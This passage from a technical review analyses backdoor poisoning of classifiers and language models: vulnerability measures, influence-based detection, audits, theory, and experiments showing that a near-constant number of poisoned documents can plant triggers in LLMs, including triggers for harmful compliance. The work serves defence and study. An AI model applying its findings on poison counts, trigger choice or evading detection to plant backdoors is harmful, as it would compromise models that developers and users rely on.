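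| Network | p | Epochs | θ, h = 0.01 | θ, h = 0.1 | θ, h = 0.2 | θ, h = 1 | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9872 | 0.9752 | 0.9026 | 42% | 95.9% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9895 | 0.9785 | 0.9169 | 72% | 97.8% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9900 | 0.9797 | 0.9281 | 53% | 97.4% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9936 | 0.9849 | 0.9377 | 81% | 98.8% |
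| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9878 | 0.9774 | 0.9189 | 88% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9902 | 0.9943 | 0.9231 | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9937 | 0.9864 | 0.9384 | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9939 | 0.9971 | 0.9403 | 95% | 98.9% |

Every value of θ is above 0.90. Cinà and colleagues take the high values as a sign that these networks are very vulnerable, and they see only subtle differences between the settings. But the backdoor success rates differ greatly. With h = 0.01, ResNet18 trained for ten epochs has θ = 0.9955 at both poison fractions, while the attack succeeds on 42% of triggered images at one fraction and 88% at the other.

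The article does not report how well θ predicts success. A separate calculation from the eight rows gives a rank correlation between θ and success rate of 0.48 for h = 0.01, 0.74 for h = 0.1, 0.83 for h = 0.2 and 0.67 for h = 1. Eight settings are too few to determine any of these precisely. The poison fraction alone has a higher rank correlation with success rate, 0.87, because every network with 15% poison had a higher success rate than every network with 5%.

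### Undoing the arctangent

The arctangent hides most of what happened in these experiments, but it is easy to reverse. Multiplying the recovered raw slope by h gives the fall in loss on triggered images between the clean model and the model trained at weight h. The following values come from this calculation and do not appear in the article:

| Network, p, epochs | Fall at h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 | h = 1 |
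|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 5%, 10 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet50, 5%, 10 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| ResNet18, 5%, 50 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| ResNet50, 5%, 50 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| ResNet18, 15%, 10 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet50, 15%, 10 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| ResNet18, 15%, 50 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| ResNet50, 15%, 50 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 43.9 | 10.6 |

The published values of θ for ResNet50 with 15% poison at h = 0.2, 0.9943 and 0.9971, are probably misprints. They imply that the loss falls by 22 and 44, compared with only about 8 and 11 when the poison has its full weight. Changing the second decimal from 9 to 8 in each would give falls of 8.1 and 9.9, in line with the rest of the table, and would lower the rank correlation for h = 0.2 from 0.83 to 0.74.

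The falls at h = 0.01 depend mainly on the length of training, ranging from 1.4 to 1.9 after ten epochs and from 4.5 to 8.0 after fifty. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn from examples that carry very little weight. The poison fraction matters a lot for success but hardly affects the falls at this h, possibly because the training objective averaged the losses on the poisoned points separately instead of summing them.

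A backdoor can also be far from working even when θ is close to 1. For ResNet18 with 15% poison and ten epochs, the loss fell by 7.8 in total, so the clean model's loss was at least 7.8. At h = 0.01 the loss had fallen by 1.4, which left it at 6.4 or more. If this is the usual average cross-entropy, the network typically gave the attacker's label a probability of about 0.2% or less. The raw slope is large because the calculation divides the fall of 1.4 by 0.01.

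Even the total fall in loss does not rank the models correctly by success rate. ResNet18 trained for fifty epochs with 5% poison had a larger fall than ResNet18 trained for ten epochs with 15% poison (8.8 against 7.8), but a much lower success rate (53% against 88%). As in the ridge example, the models may have had different starting losses.

The table gives little support for using fewer epochs as a defence. Cutting training from fifty epochs to ten lowered backdoor success by about 11 points for ResNet18 and 9 for ResNet50 at the lower poison fraction, but by less than a point for both at the higher one. Some convex learners stayed accurate while mostly resisting the backdoor, but the networks did not do so in any of the eight settings. Cinà and colleagues did not vary the strength of a penalty on the networks' parameters, so the table does not show whether strong regularization would protect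 a network.

### Finding poisoned examples after training

Researchers have had more success using influence estimates in neural networks to find poison already in the training data. If a triggered input receives the wrong label, the training examples with the most influence on that prediction should include the poisoned ones. The standard estimates often miss them, for reasons Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explained in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

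The first experiment used a network trained to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 MNIST images of the digit 0 labelled as airplanes. The trained network classified every new 0 as an airplane. Without the added zeros, classification of MNIST test images was close to random, so the zeros were clearly responsible. Yet over 30 trained networks, none of the four standard methods consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

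This happens because an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the label, as in logistic regression. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient is scaled by one minus the probability the network assigns to the label. This factor is 0.05 for a clean image classified with 95% confidence and 0.0001 for a poisoned image at 99.99%. The poisoned image will therefore rank below the clean one unless it matches the test image 500 times better in other respects.

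A network's predictions on poisoned examples often reach very high confidence because the examples reinforce one another. A trigger is a simple feature that always comes with the same label, so a network learns it quickly. In the test with zeros, the median loss on the added images was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. The ridge example with ten copies of a poisoned point had the same problem.

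Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected this by renormalizing, which means dividing each gradient by its length. Only its direction then counts, so a confidently classified example can rank highly if it pulls the parameters the same way as the test input. Their best general method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), also looks at several saved versions of the network from different stages of training:

GAS(z, z_test) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) cos(∇L(z, wₜ), ∇L(z_test, wₜ))

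In this formula, wₜ are the parameters at stage t, ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and b is the number of examples in a batch. The test input's label is the final network's prediction. Looking at earlier stages helps because the poisoned examples may still have had a high loss then. GAS contains no H⁻¹, so its success is not evidence that the influence function formula works in networks. But renormalizing the influence function itself also improved its ranking of poisoned examples in all the attacks tested.

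Large differences between layers can remain after this correction. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that in one of their networks, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. They therefore also tried renormalizing each layer separately, a version they call GAS-L.

### Detection without a known target

Ranking training examples in this way requires a triggered test input, which a defender may not recognize. Hammoudeh and Lowd looked for test inputs with unusually many highly influential training examples, assuming that ordinary predictions depend on many weak influences. After identifying a likely target, they removed the most influential training examples, retrained the network, and repeated this until the target's label changed.

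The experiments tested the removal method on two backdoor attacks, starting from a known target. One attack used recordings of spoken digits with a short burst of noise as the trigger. The other used altered images from two CIFAR10 classes, with 150 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000. GAS removed 98.4% of the relevant poisoned recordings and 0.07% of the clean ones. For the image attack, it removed 87.6% of the poisoned images and 0.50% of the clean ones. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

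The procedure continues until the attack fails on the chosen target, so the success rate there was zero in both cases. The results on other triggered inputs are more informative. Backdoor success over all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images. GAS-L lowered the figure for images to 6.7%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the method may fail if there are very few poisoned examples, if these look no more influential than clean ones, or if they make up a large share of the data, such as 10%. Cinà and colleagues used that poison fraction for their convex learners. At that level, the poisoned examples may be too common to stand out, even though the model is very likely to have learned the backdoor.

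Many detectors look for poisoned examples that form a separate cluster in a trained network's internal features, but newer attacks can mix them in with the clean ones. In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead clustered examples by their estimated influence on the network's parameters. They measured separation with several statistics, including the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. This score was 122% higher on average than with internal features.

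The experiments covered eight attacks on three datasets. The average attack success rate was 47.2% after a defence based on internal features and 3.8% after one based on influence. This is a large improvement, but the influence-based defence may still fail against some attacks. Its average would be almost the same if one attack succeeded 30% of the time and the other seven never did.

Results like these also depend on the choice of test. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 representative defences and found that their effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the image backdoor in a two-class CIFAR-10 task, so their result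 is weak evidence of how well GAS would do on larger and more varied image datasets.

### A test on summarization models

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied influence estimates to language models in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They fine-tuned nine models to summarize documents from six datasets, after altering some of the training summaries to reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a social bias. The attacks used no trigger, so a successful one changed the model's summaries of ordinary documents. The study therefore tests poison detection in general rather than backdoors specifically.

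They used an approximation called DataInf to estimate each training example's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean documents. They kept the 20% of examples with the largest estimates, positive or negative, then applied checks designed for the four kinds of alteration. One check compared the sentiment of a summary with that of its document.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% by influence contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the alteration. A random selection of the same size would contain 20%, so influence clearly helped to find them. But precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was at most 43%. The later checks raised it to between 86% and 96%. These checks look for the kinds of alteration that the attacks used, so a defender facing an unexpected kind could not count on the same precision.

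The reported recall, the share of poisoned examples found, was between 84% and 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the shares of poisoned examples in the top 20%. For BART-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters, only 86% of the examples with reversed sentiment reached the checks, yet the reported recall is 93%. The checks can only discard examples, so recall over the whole dataset could not exceed 86%. If the reported figures describe recall among the examples that reached the checks, overall recall would be between about 60% and 80%.

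Thota and Nilizadeh also spread the poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence to imitate an attacker who knows about the defence. They reported that recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, so detection by influence weakens when an attacker can avoid examples that stand out.

They obtained these results without renormalizing by loss, which seems to conflict with the failure in the test with zeros. The poisoned examples here had no trigger, which may explain the difference. A trigger gives the network an easy way to fit the poisoned examples without changing its predictions elsewhere, so their loss can become very low. An altered summary of an ordinary document contradicts the clean examples, so the model may continue to fit it badly. The gradient for that example would then remain large, and the standard estimate would still rank it highly.

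### Why good detection is weak evidence for the slope

The detection results support one assumption behind the backdoor learning slope. In a network, the gradients of poisoned examples and triggered test inputs point in similar enough directions to stand out from the gradients of thousands of clean examples. Without this similarity, a sum of pairwise influences would be only weakly related to the backdoor.

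These experiments provide much less evidence about whether the slope measures vulnerability in advance. A detector examines a model that has learned the backdoor, so the model's loss on the poisoned examples is usually low. The slope is computed on a clean model, which has a high loss on them. The problem that Hammoudeh and Lowd solved therefore hardly arises for the slope, and their solution does not make it more accurate.

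Renormalizing would remove information that a vulnerability measure needs. Two clean networks could have gradients pointing in the same directions while one learns the backdoor ten times as fast, because its gradients are longer or its objective is flatter. This difference does not affect a ranking of examples within one network, but it matters when choosing the safer network. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested detection only on attacks that had succeeded, so their tests do not compare networks that learned a backdoor with networks that resisted it.

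The ResNet experiments come closest to a direct test of the slope in neural networks, but they cover only eight settings and estimate the slope by training on the poisoned data.

Researchers have also used influence scores to predict which examples implant a backdoor best. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for single examples can be misleading because the examples interact. In three language-model tests, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were poisoned. A slope calculated for one random set of poisoned points could therefore badly understate the risk from a better-chosen set.

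## Evidence that does not use influence functions

According to the slope formula, a model learns a backdoor faster if it is weakly regularized, the training data contains more poison, or the trigger is stronger. Other researchers have studied these factors without computing influence. Some proved what a given kind of model can learn, and others trained models on poisoned data and counted the poisoned examples an attack needs. Errors in a Hessian or a linear approximation cannot affect these results, so they are a useful check on the formula.

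### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a backdoor is possible. In their setup, a learner chooses from a fixed family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and one of these, h*, labels every input correctly. The attacker takes points from one class, applies a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and adds the poisoned points to the training data. The learner then picks any classifier that makes no errors on the combined data.

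Whether a backdoor attack works depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. A family of classifiers has a capacity of at least k if there are k nonempty, non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the family gives those labels and still agrees with the true labeling function h* on clean data with probability 1. For backdoors, each set consists of the triggered versions of the inputs under attack.

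Their main result is that a backdoor attack of this kind can succeed exactly when this capacity is at least 1. When it is, some trigger will work if the attacker adds enough poisoned examples. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

For a linear classifier with d features, the capacity is at least d − s if the clean data occupy only s dimensions. A 3 × 3 patch of pixels that are dark in every clean image therefore provides a capacity of at least nine.

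The capacity is zero for a linear classifier when the clean data leave no gaps. Suppose there are two features, clean points can fall anywhere in a disc around the origin, and the class boundary must pass through the origin. Any other line through the origin disagrees with the true boundary on two wedges of the disc, and some clean points will fall in those wedges. A classifier that gives the attacker's label to triggered points inside the disc must therefore make errors on clean data. The proof covers any convex region in any number of dimensions, but it requires triggered inputs to stay inside the region. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so few image classifiers would have this protection.

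Both capacity and the slope indicate that directions unused by the clean data are dangerous, but capacity does not depend on λ. In the ridge example, the clean data does not use the trigger feature, so the capacity is at least 1 whether λ is 1 or 10. The attack needs one poisoned point when λ = 1 and four copies of it when λ = 10, so stronger regularization in this example makes the attack harder but not impossible.

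Another of Manoj and Blum's theorems comes closer to describing the effect of regularization. Let γ be the distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest clean point, and suppose the learner's weight vector can be no longer than 1/γ. The loss is zero only if every training point scores at least 1 for its label. A trigger of length γ or less can change a score by at most 1, but a point that scores 1 for its true class needs a change of 2 to score 1 for the attacker's class. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit them all.

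A trigger of length 2γ could produce the necessary change, so limiting the weights only guards against short triggers. The t²/λ term in the ridge example describes a similar trade-off. The theorem also doesn't determine which examples the learner will fail to fit. The learner could fit the poisoned examples and fail on some clean ones instead.

### Auditing a pipeline with a planted task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, measured neural networks' resistance to backdoors by poisoning the training data. They planted a simple task in which a random pattern covering 5% of the input always comes with the same label. They trained models with different fractions of poisoned data and recorded how often each model gave that label to inputs with the pattern. The resistance point is the poison fraction at which this success rate rises most steeply. In practice, they used the fraction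 at which the rate is halfway between its minimum and maximum.

The pattern is deliberately large, so that a network learns it from fewer examples than any realistic backdoor would need. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think backdoors with triggers this large are pointless, because an attacker can fool an unpoisoned model with a specially designed patch covering 2–10% of an image. By that standard, both CIFAR10 patches that Cinà and colleagues used were too large to be realistic.

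The next step was to search for training settings that kept the model accurate while making the planted task hard to learn. The search covered settings such as batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the amount of random noise in the labels. During the search, they set the poison fraction to twice the original resistance point. The results before and after were as follows, with the numbers of examples calculated here from the published percentages:

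| Dataset | Accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

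The search raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. This is better evidence that some settings make a network both accurate and resistant than the eight ResNet runs of Cinà and colleagues, none of which mostly resisted the attack. But the resistance is slight in absolute terms. An attacker can still plant the pattern by adding 16 images to CIFAR-10, while 10% poison, the fraction Cinà and colleagues used for the slope, would be about 5,000 images. Larger increases in resistance lowered accuracy more, to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 when the resistance point rose about ninefold and to 46.9% when it rose a hundredfold.

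The study supports a link between complexity and vulnerability only broadly. Weight decay is the closest equivalent of λ, but on CIFAR-10 it was among the least important settings for resistance, with a score of 0.01 against 0.07 for momentum and 0.06 for label noise. The search covered weight decay only up to 0.001, and each CIFAR-10 model was trained for just ten epochs, so a stronger penalty might have mattered more.

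Overall accuracy also doesn't fully reflect the drawbacks of settings that make a model more resistant to backdoors. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. Training that limits the effect of small groups of unusual examples will tend to limit the effect of rare but legitimate ones too.

#### Cost and assumptions compared with the slope

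The audit needs far more computation than the slope, which for a convex learner takes only one clean training run per setting. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models to search for accurate settings, 360 to search for resistant ones, and 27 to measure resistance points. Each CIFAR-10 model took 8 to 10 minutes to train, so the two searches alone would take a single graphics processor about 70 hours. Most developers already search for accurate settings, so the first 99 models may not add to their computation.

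The audit avoids most of the slope's assumptions. It doesn't need a Hessian, a convex objective or access to the inside of the training procedure. It also works if someone has already poisoned the data with a different trigger, whereas the slope assumes clean starting data. Unlike θ, the audit's result is an amount of poison, which a developer can compare directly with what an attacker could contribute.

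The audit assumes that the planted task is easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this with four other attacks on CIFAR-10, including one with a single-pixel trigger and one that kept every label correct. The attacks had resistance points between 0.018% and 0.256%, all above the planted task's 0.006%. The settings chosen with the planted task raised the attacks' resistance points by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. This suggests that resistance to one trigger carries over to others to some extent, although four attacks on one dataset cannot establish that the planted task is always the easiest.

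### Fraction or number of poisoned examples

The audit's comparison of how hard the RTE and ImageNet models are to poison depends on whether poisoned examples are counted or measured as a fraction of the training set. As a fraction, the RTE model's original resistance point is 100 times the ImageNet model's. But RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so the attacker needs about ten of them, compared with about 51 ImageNet images. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of dataset size.

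Researchers have often reported the amount of poison as a fraction of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), for example, recorded it as a percentage for each study. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger datasets offer protection because the attacker must produce more poison.

Manoj and Blum had already given a theoretical reason to doubt this. When the capacity is at least 1, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees a successful attack does not depend on the amount of clean data. It does grow with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. But the theorem gives only a sufficient number, and an attack may need far fewer, so this growth does not show that more flexible models need more poison.

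#### Experiments on language models

The largest test of the question is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount.

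Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The goal of the attack was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Three training runs for each combination produced 72 models.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

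These three counts only place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents. It could have risen from 110 to 240 between the smallest and largest models without changing any of these outcomes. Measurements during training give finer evidence. The backdoor appeared after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

Model size and dataset size also grew together in the main experiment. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution by clean data. The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects, as do the fine-tuning experiments, which used the same model throughout. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.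 They fitted a formula to these results and estimated that a 50% success rate required about 17 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 20 in the largest, but they caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

In a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the trigger made the model answer in German. The attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This agrees with the audit's finding that training settings affect how much poison an attack needs.

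#### Why the number can stay constant

The ridge example suggests one way in which clean data could fail to dilute a backdoor. With n clean points, split evenly between the classes, the backdoor works when the number of copies of the poisoned point exceeds

nλ / (λ(1 + t²) + nt²)

As n grows, this approaches λ/t², which does not depend on n. More clean data hold the weight on the class feature more firmly in place, but not the weight on the trigger. The result is different if λ grows along with n, as it does when the software averages the losses and leaves the penalty fixed. With t = 1, the smallest numbers of copies that work are:

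| Clean points | λ fixed at 10 | λ equal to the number of clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 9 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 334 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3,334 |

The attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples in the first case and a constant fraction in the second. For convex learners, the table implies that collecting more data gives a developer almost no protection if the summed-loss λ stays fixed. A ridge classifier is far too simple to explain what happens in a language model.

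#### What this means for a slope at a fixed fraction

The slope is compatible with a constant number of poisoned points. In the ridge example with λ fixed at 10 and t = 1, one poisoned point has a raw slope of −0.34 with ten clean points and about −0.40 with very many. A problem arises when a developer compares datasets of different sizes at a fixed poison fraction. At 10%, a dataset of 1,500 examples gets 150 poisoned points and a dataset of 150,000 gets 15,000. With summed losses, the larger dataset would have a slope roughly 100 times as steep, mainly because the hypothetical attacker has 100 times as many poisoned points.

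This does not affect comparisons within Cinà and colleagues' convex experiments, because every task had 1,500 training images. For other datasets, it makes more sense to choose the number of examples an attacker could plausibly contribute, then sum the losses over that many examples.

The effect of poison also depends on when it appears in training, which neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples captures. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Training poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on 100 examples that corrected the unwanted behaviour also reduced the attack's success to below 30%. The influence formula treats the training set as unordered, which is accurate for a convex learner trained to its minimum but not for a language model that usually sees each document once.

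### Trigger direction and strength

The size of a trigger can greatly affect how many poisoned images it needs to reach its resistance point. In the audit, with the original CIFAR-10 settings, the single-pixel trigger needed about 97, while the pattern covering 5% of the image needed three.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed the effect of a trigger's direction as well as its size. In their setup, the attacker adds the same vector to a random fraction p of the training inputs and gives them all one label. They count the attack as successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

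They proved that the poisoned model's expected error on triggered inputs is at most

E/p + C(T/p)^α

E is the model's expected error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C and α depend on the loss function. T is the probability that a clean point lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction, taking whichever class gives the larger value. T is smaller when the trigger is longer or when the data vary less in its direction, because fewer clean points then resemble triggered ones. The bound for clean inputs is the same with 1 − p in place of p.

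For classes with Gaussian distributions, Wang and colleagues showed that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the data vary least. The trigger's length must then grow roughly with the square root of ln n, where n is the size of the dataset, so a dataset of 1.5 million examples would require a trigger only about 40% longer than a dataset of 1,500 would. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it will succeed.

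This largely agrees with the slope, because directions in which the clean data hardly vary usually have low curvature. The claim that a trigger of any length will work can hold even though the t²/λ term is tiny for a weak trigger, because Wang and colleagues hold the poison fraction fixed while the dataset grows, so the number of poisoned points grows too. In the ridge example with λ = 10 and t = 0.1, poison equal to 10% of the clean data is too little with 1,500 clean points but enough with 10,000.

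The two accounts can give different results for a direction that separates the classes. Wang and colleagues consider only variation within each class and assume a learner flexible enough to fit the poisoned data. In the ridge example, the clean points of the negative class have a class feature of exactly −1. By their theorem, a trigger that moves this value to −0.9 would succeed, because no clean points lie there and a flexible learner could treat −0.9 as a special case. The ridge classifier could not treat it as a special case without also changing the label at −1. The slope calculation accounts for the learner and gives this direction a high curvature.

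Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two artificial classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. They used 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned, and triggers of three lengths and five angles. Longer triggers led to fewer errors, and triggers along the second axis worked best, as predicted. However, this axis is at right angles to the line between the class centres, so the experiment does not show whether the low variance or the angle made the trigger effective.

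Another experiment varied the brightness of a corner patch on real images. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 increased backdoor success from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%. The bound for clean inputs predicts this rise, because a brighter patch makes triggered images easier to tell apart from clean ones.

The theory does not cover the case that Souly and colleagues tested, in which the poison fraction p shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The term E/p may then stay large even when E is small, so the bound no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues leave this case open and conjecture that success depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.
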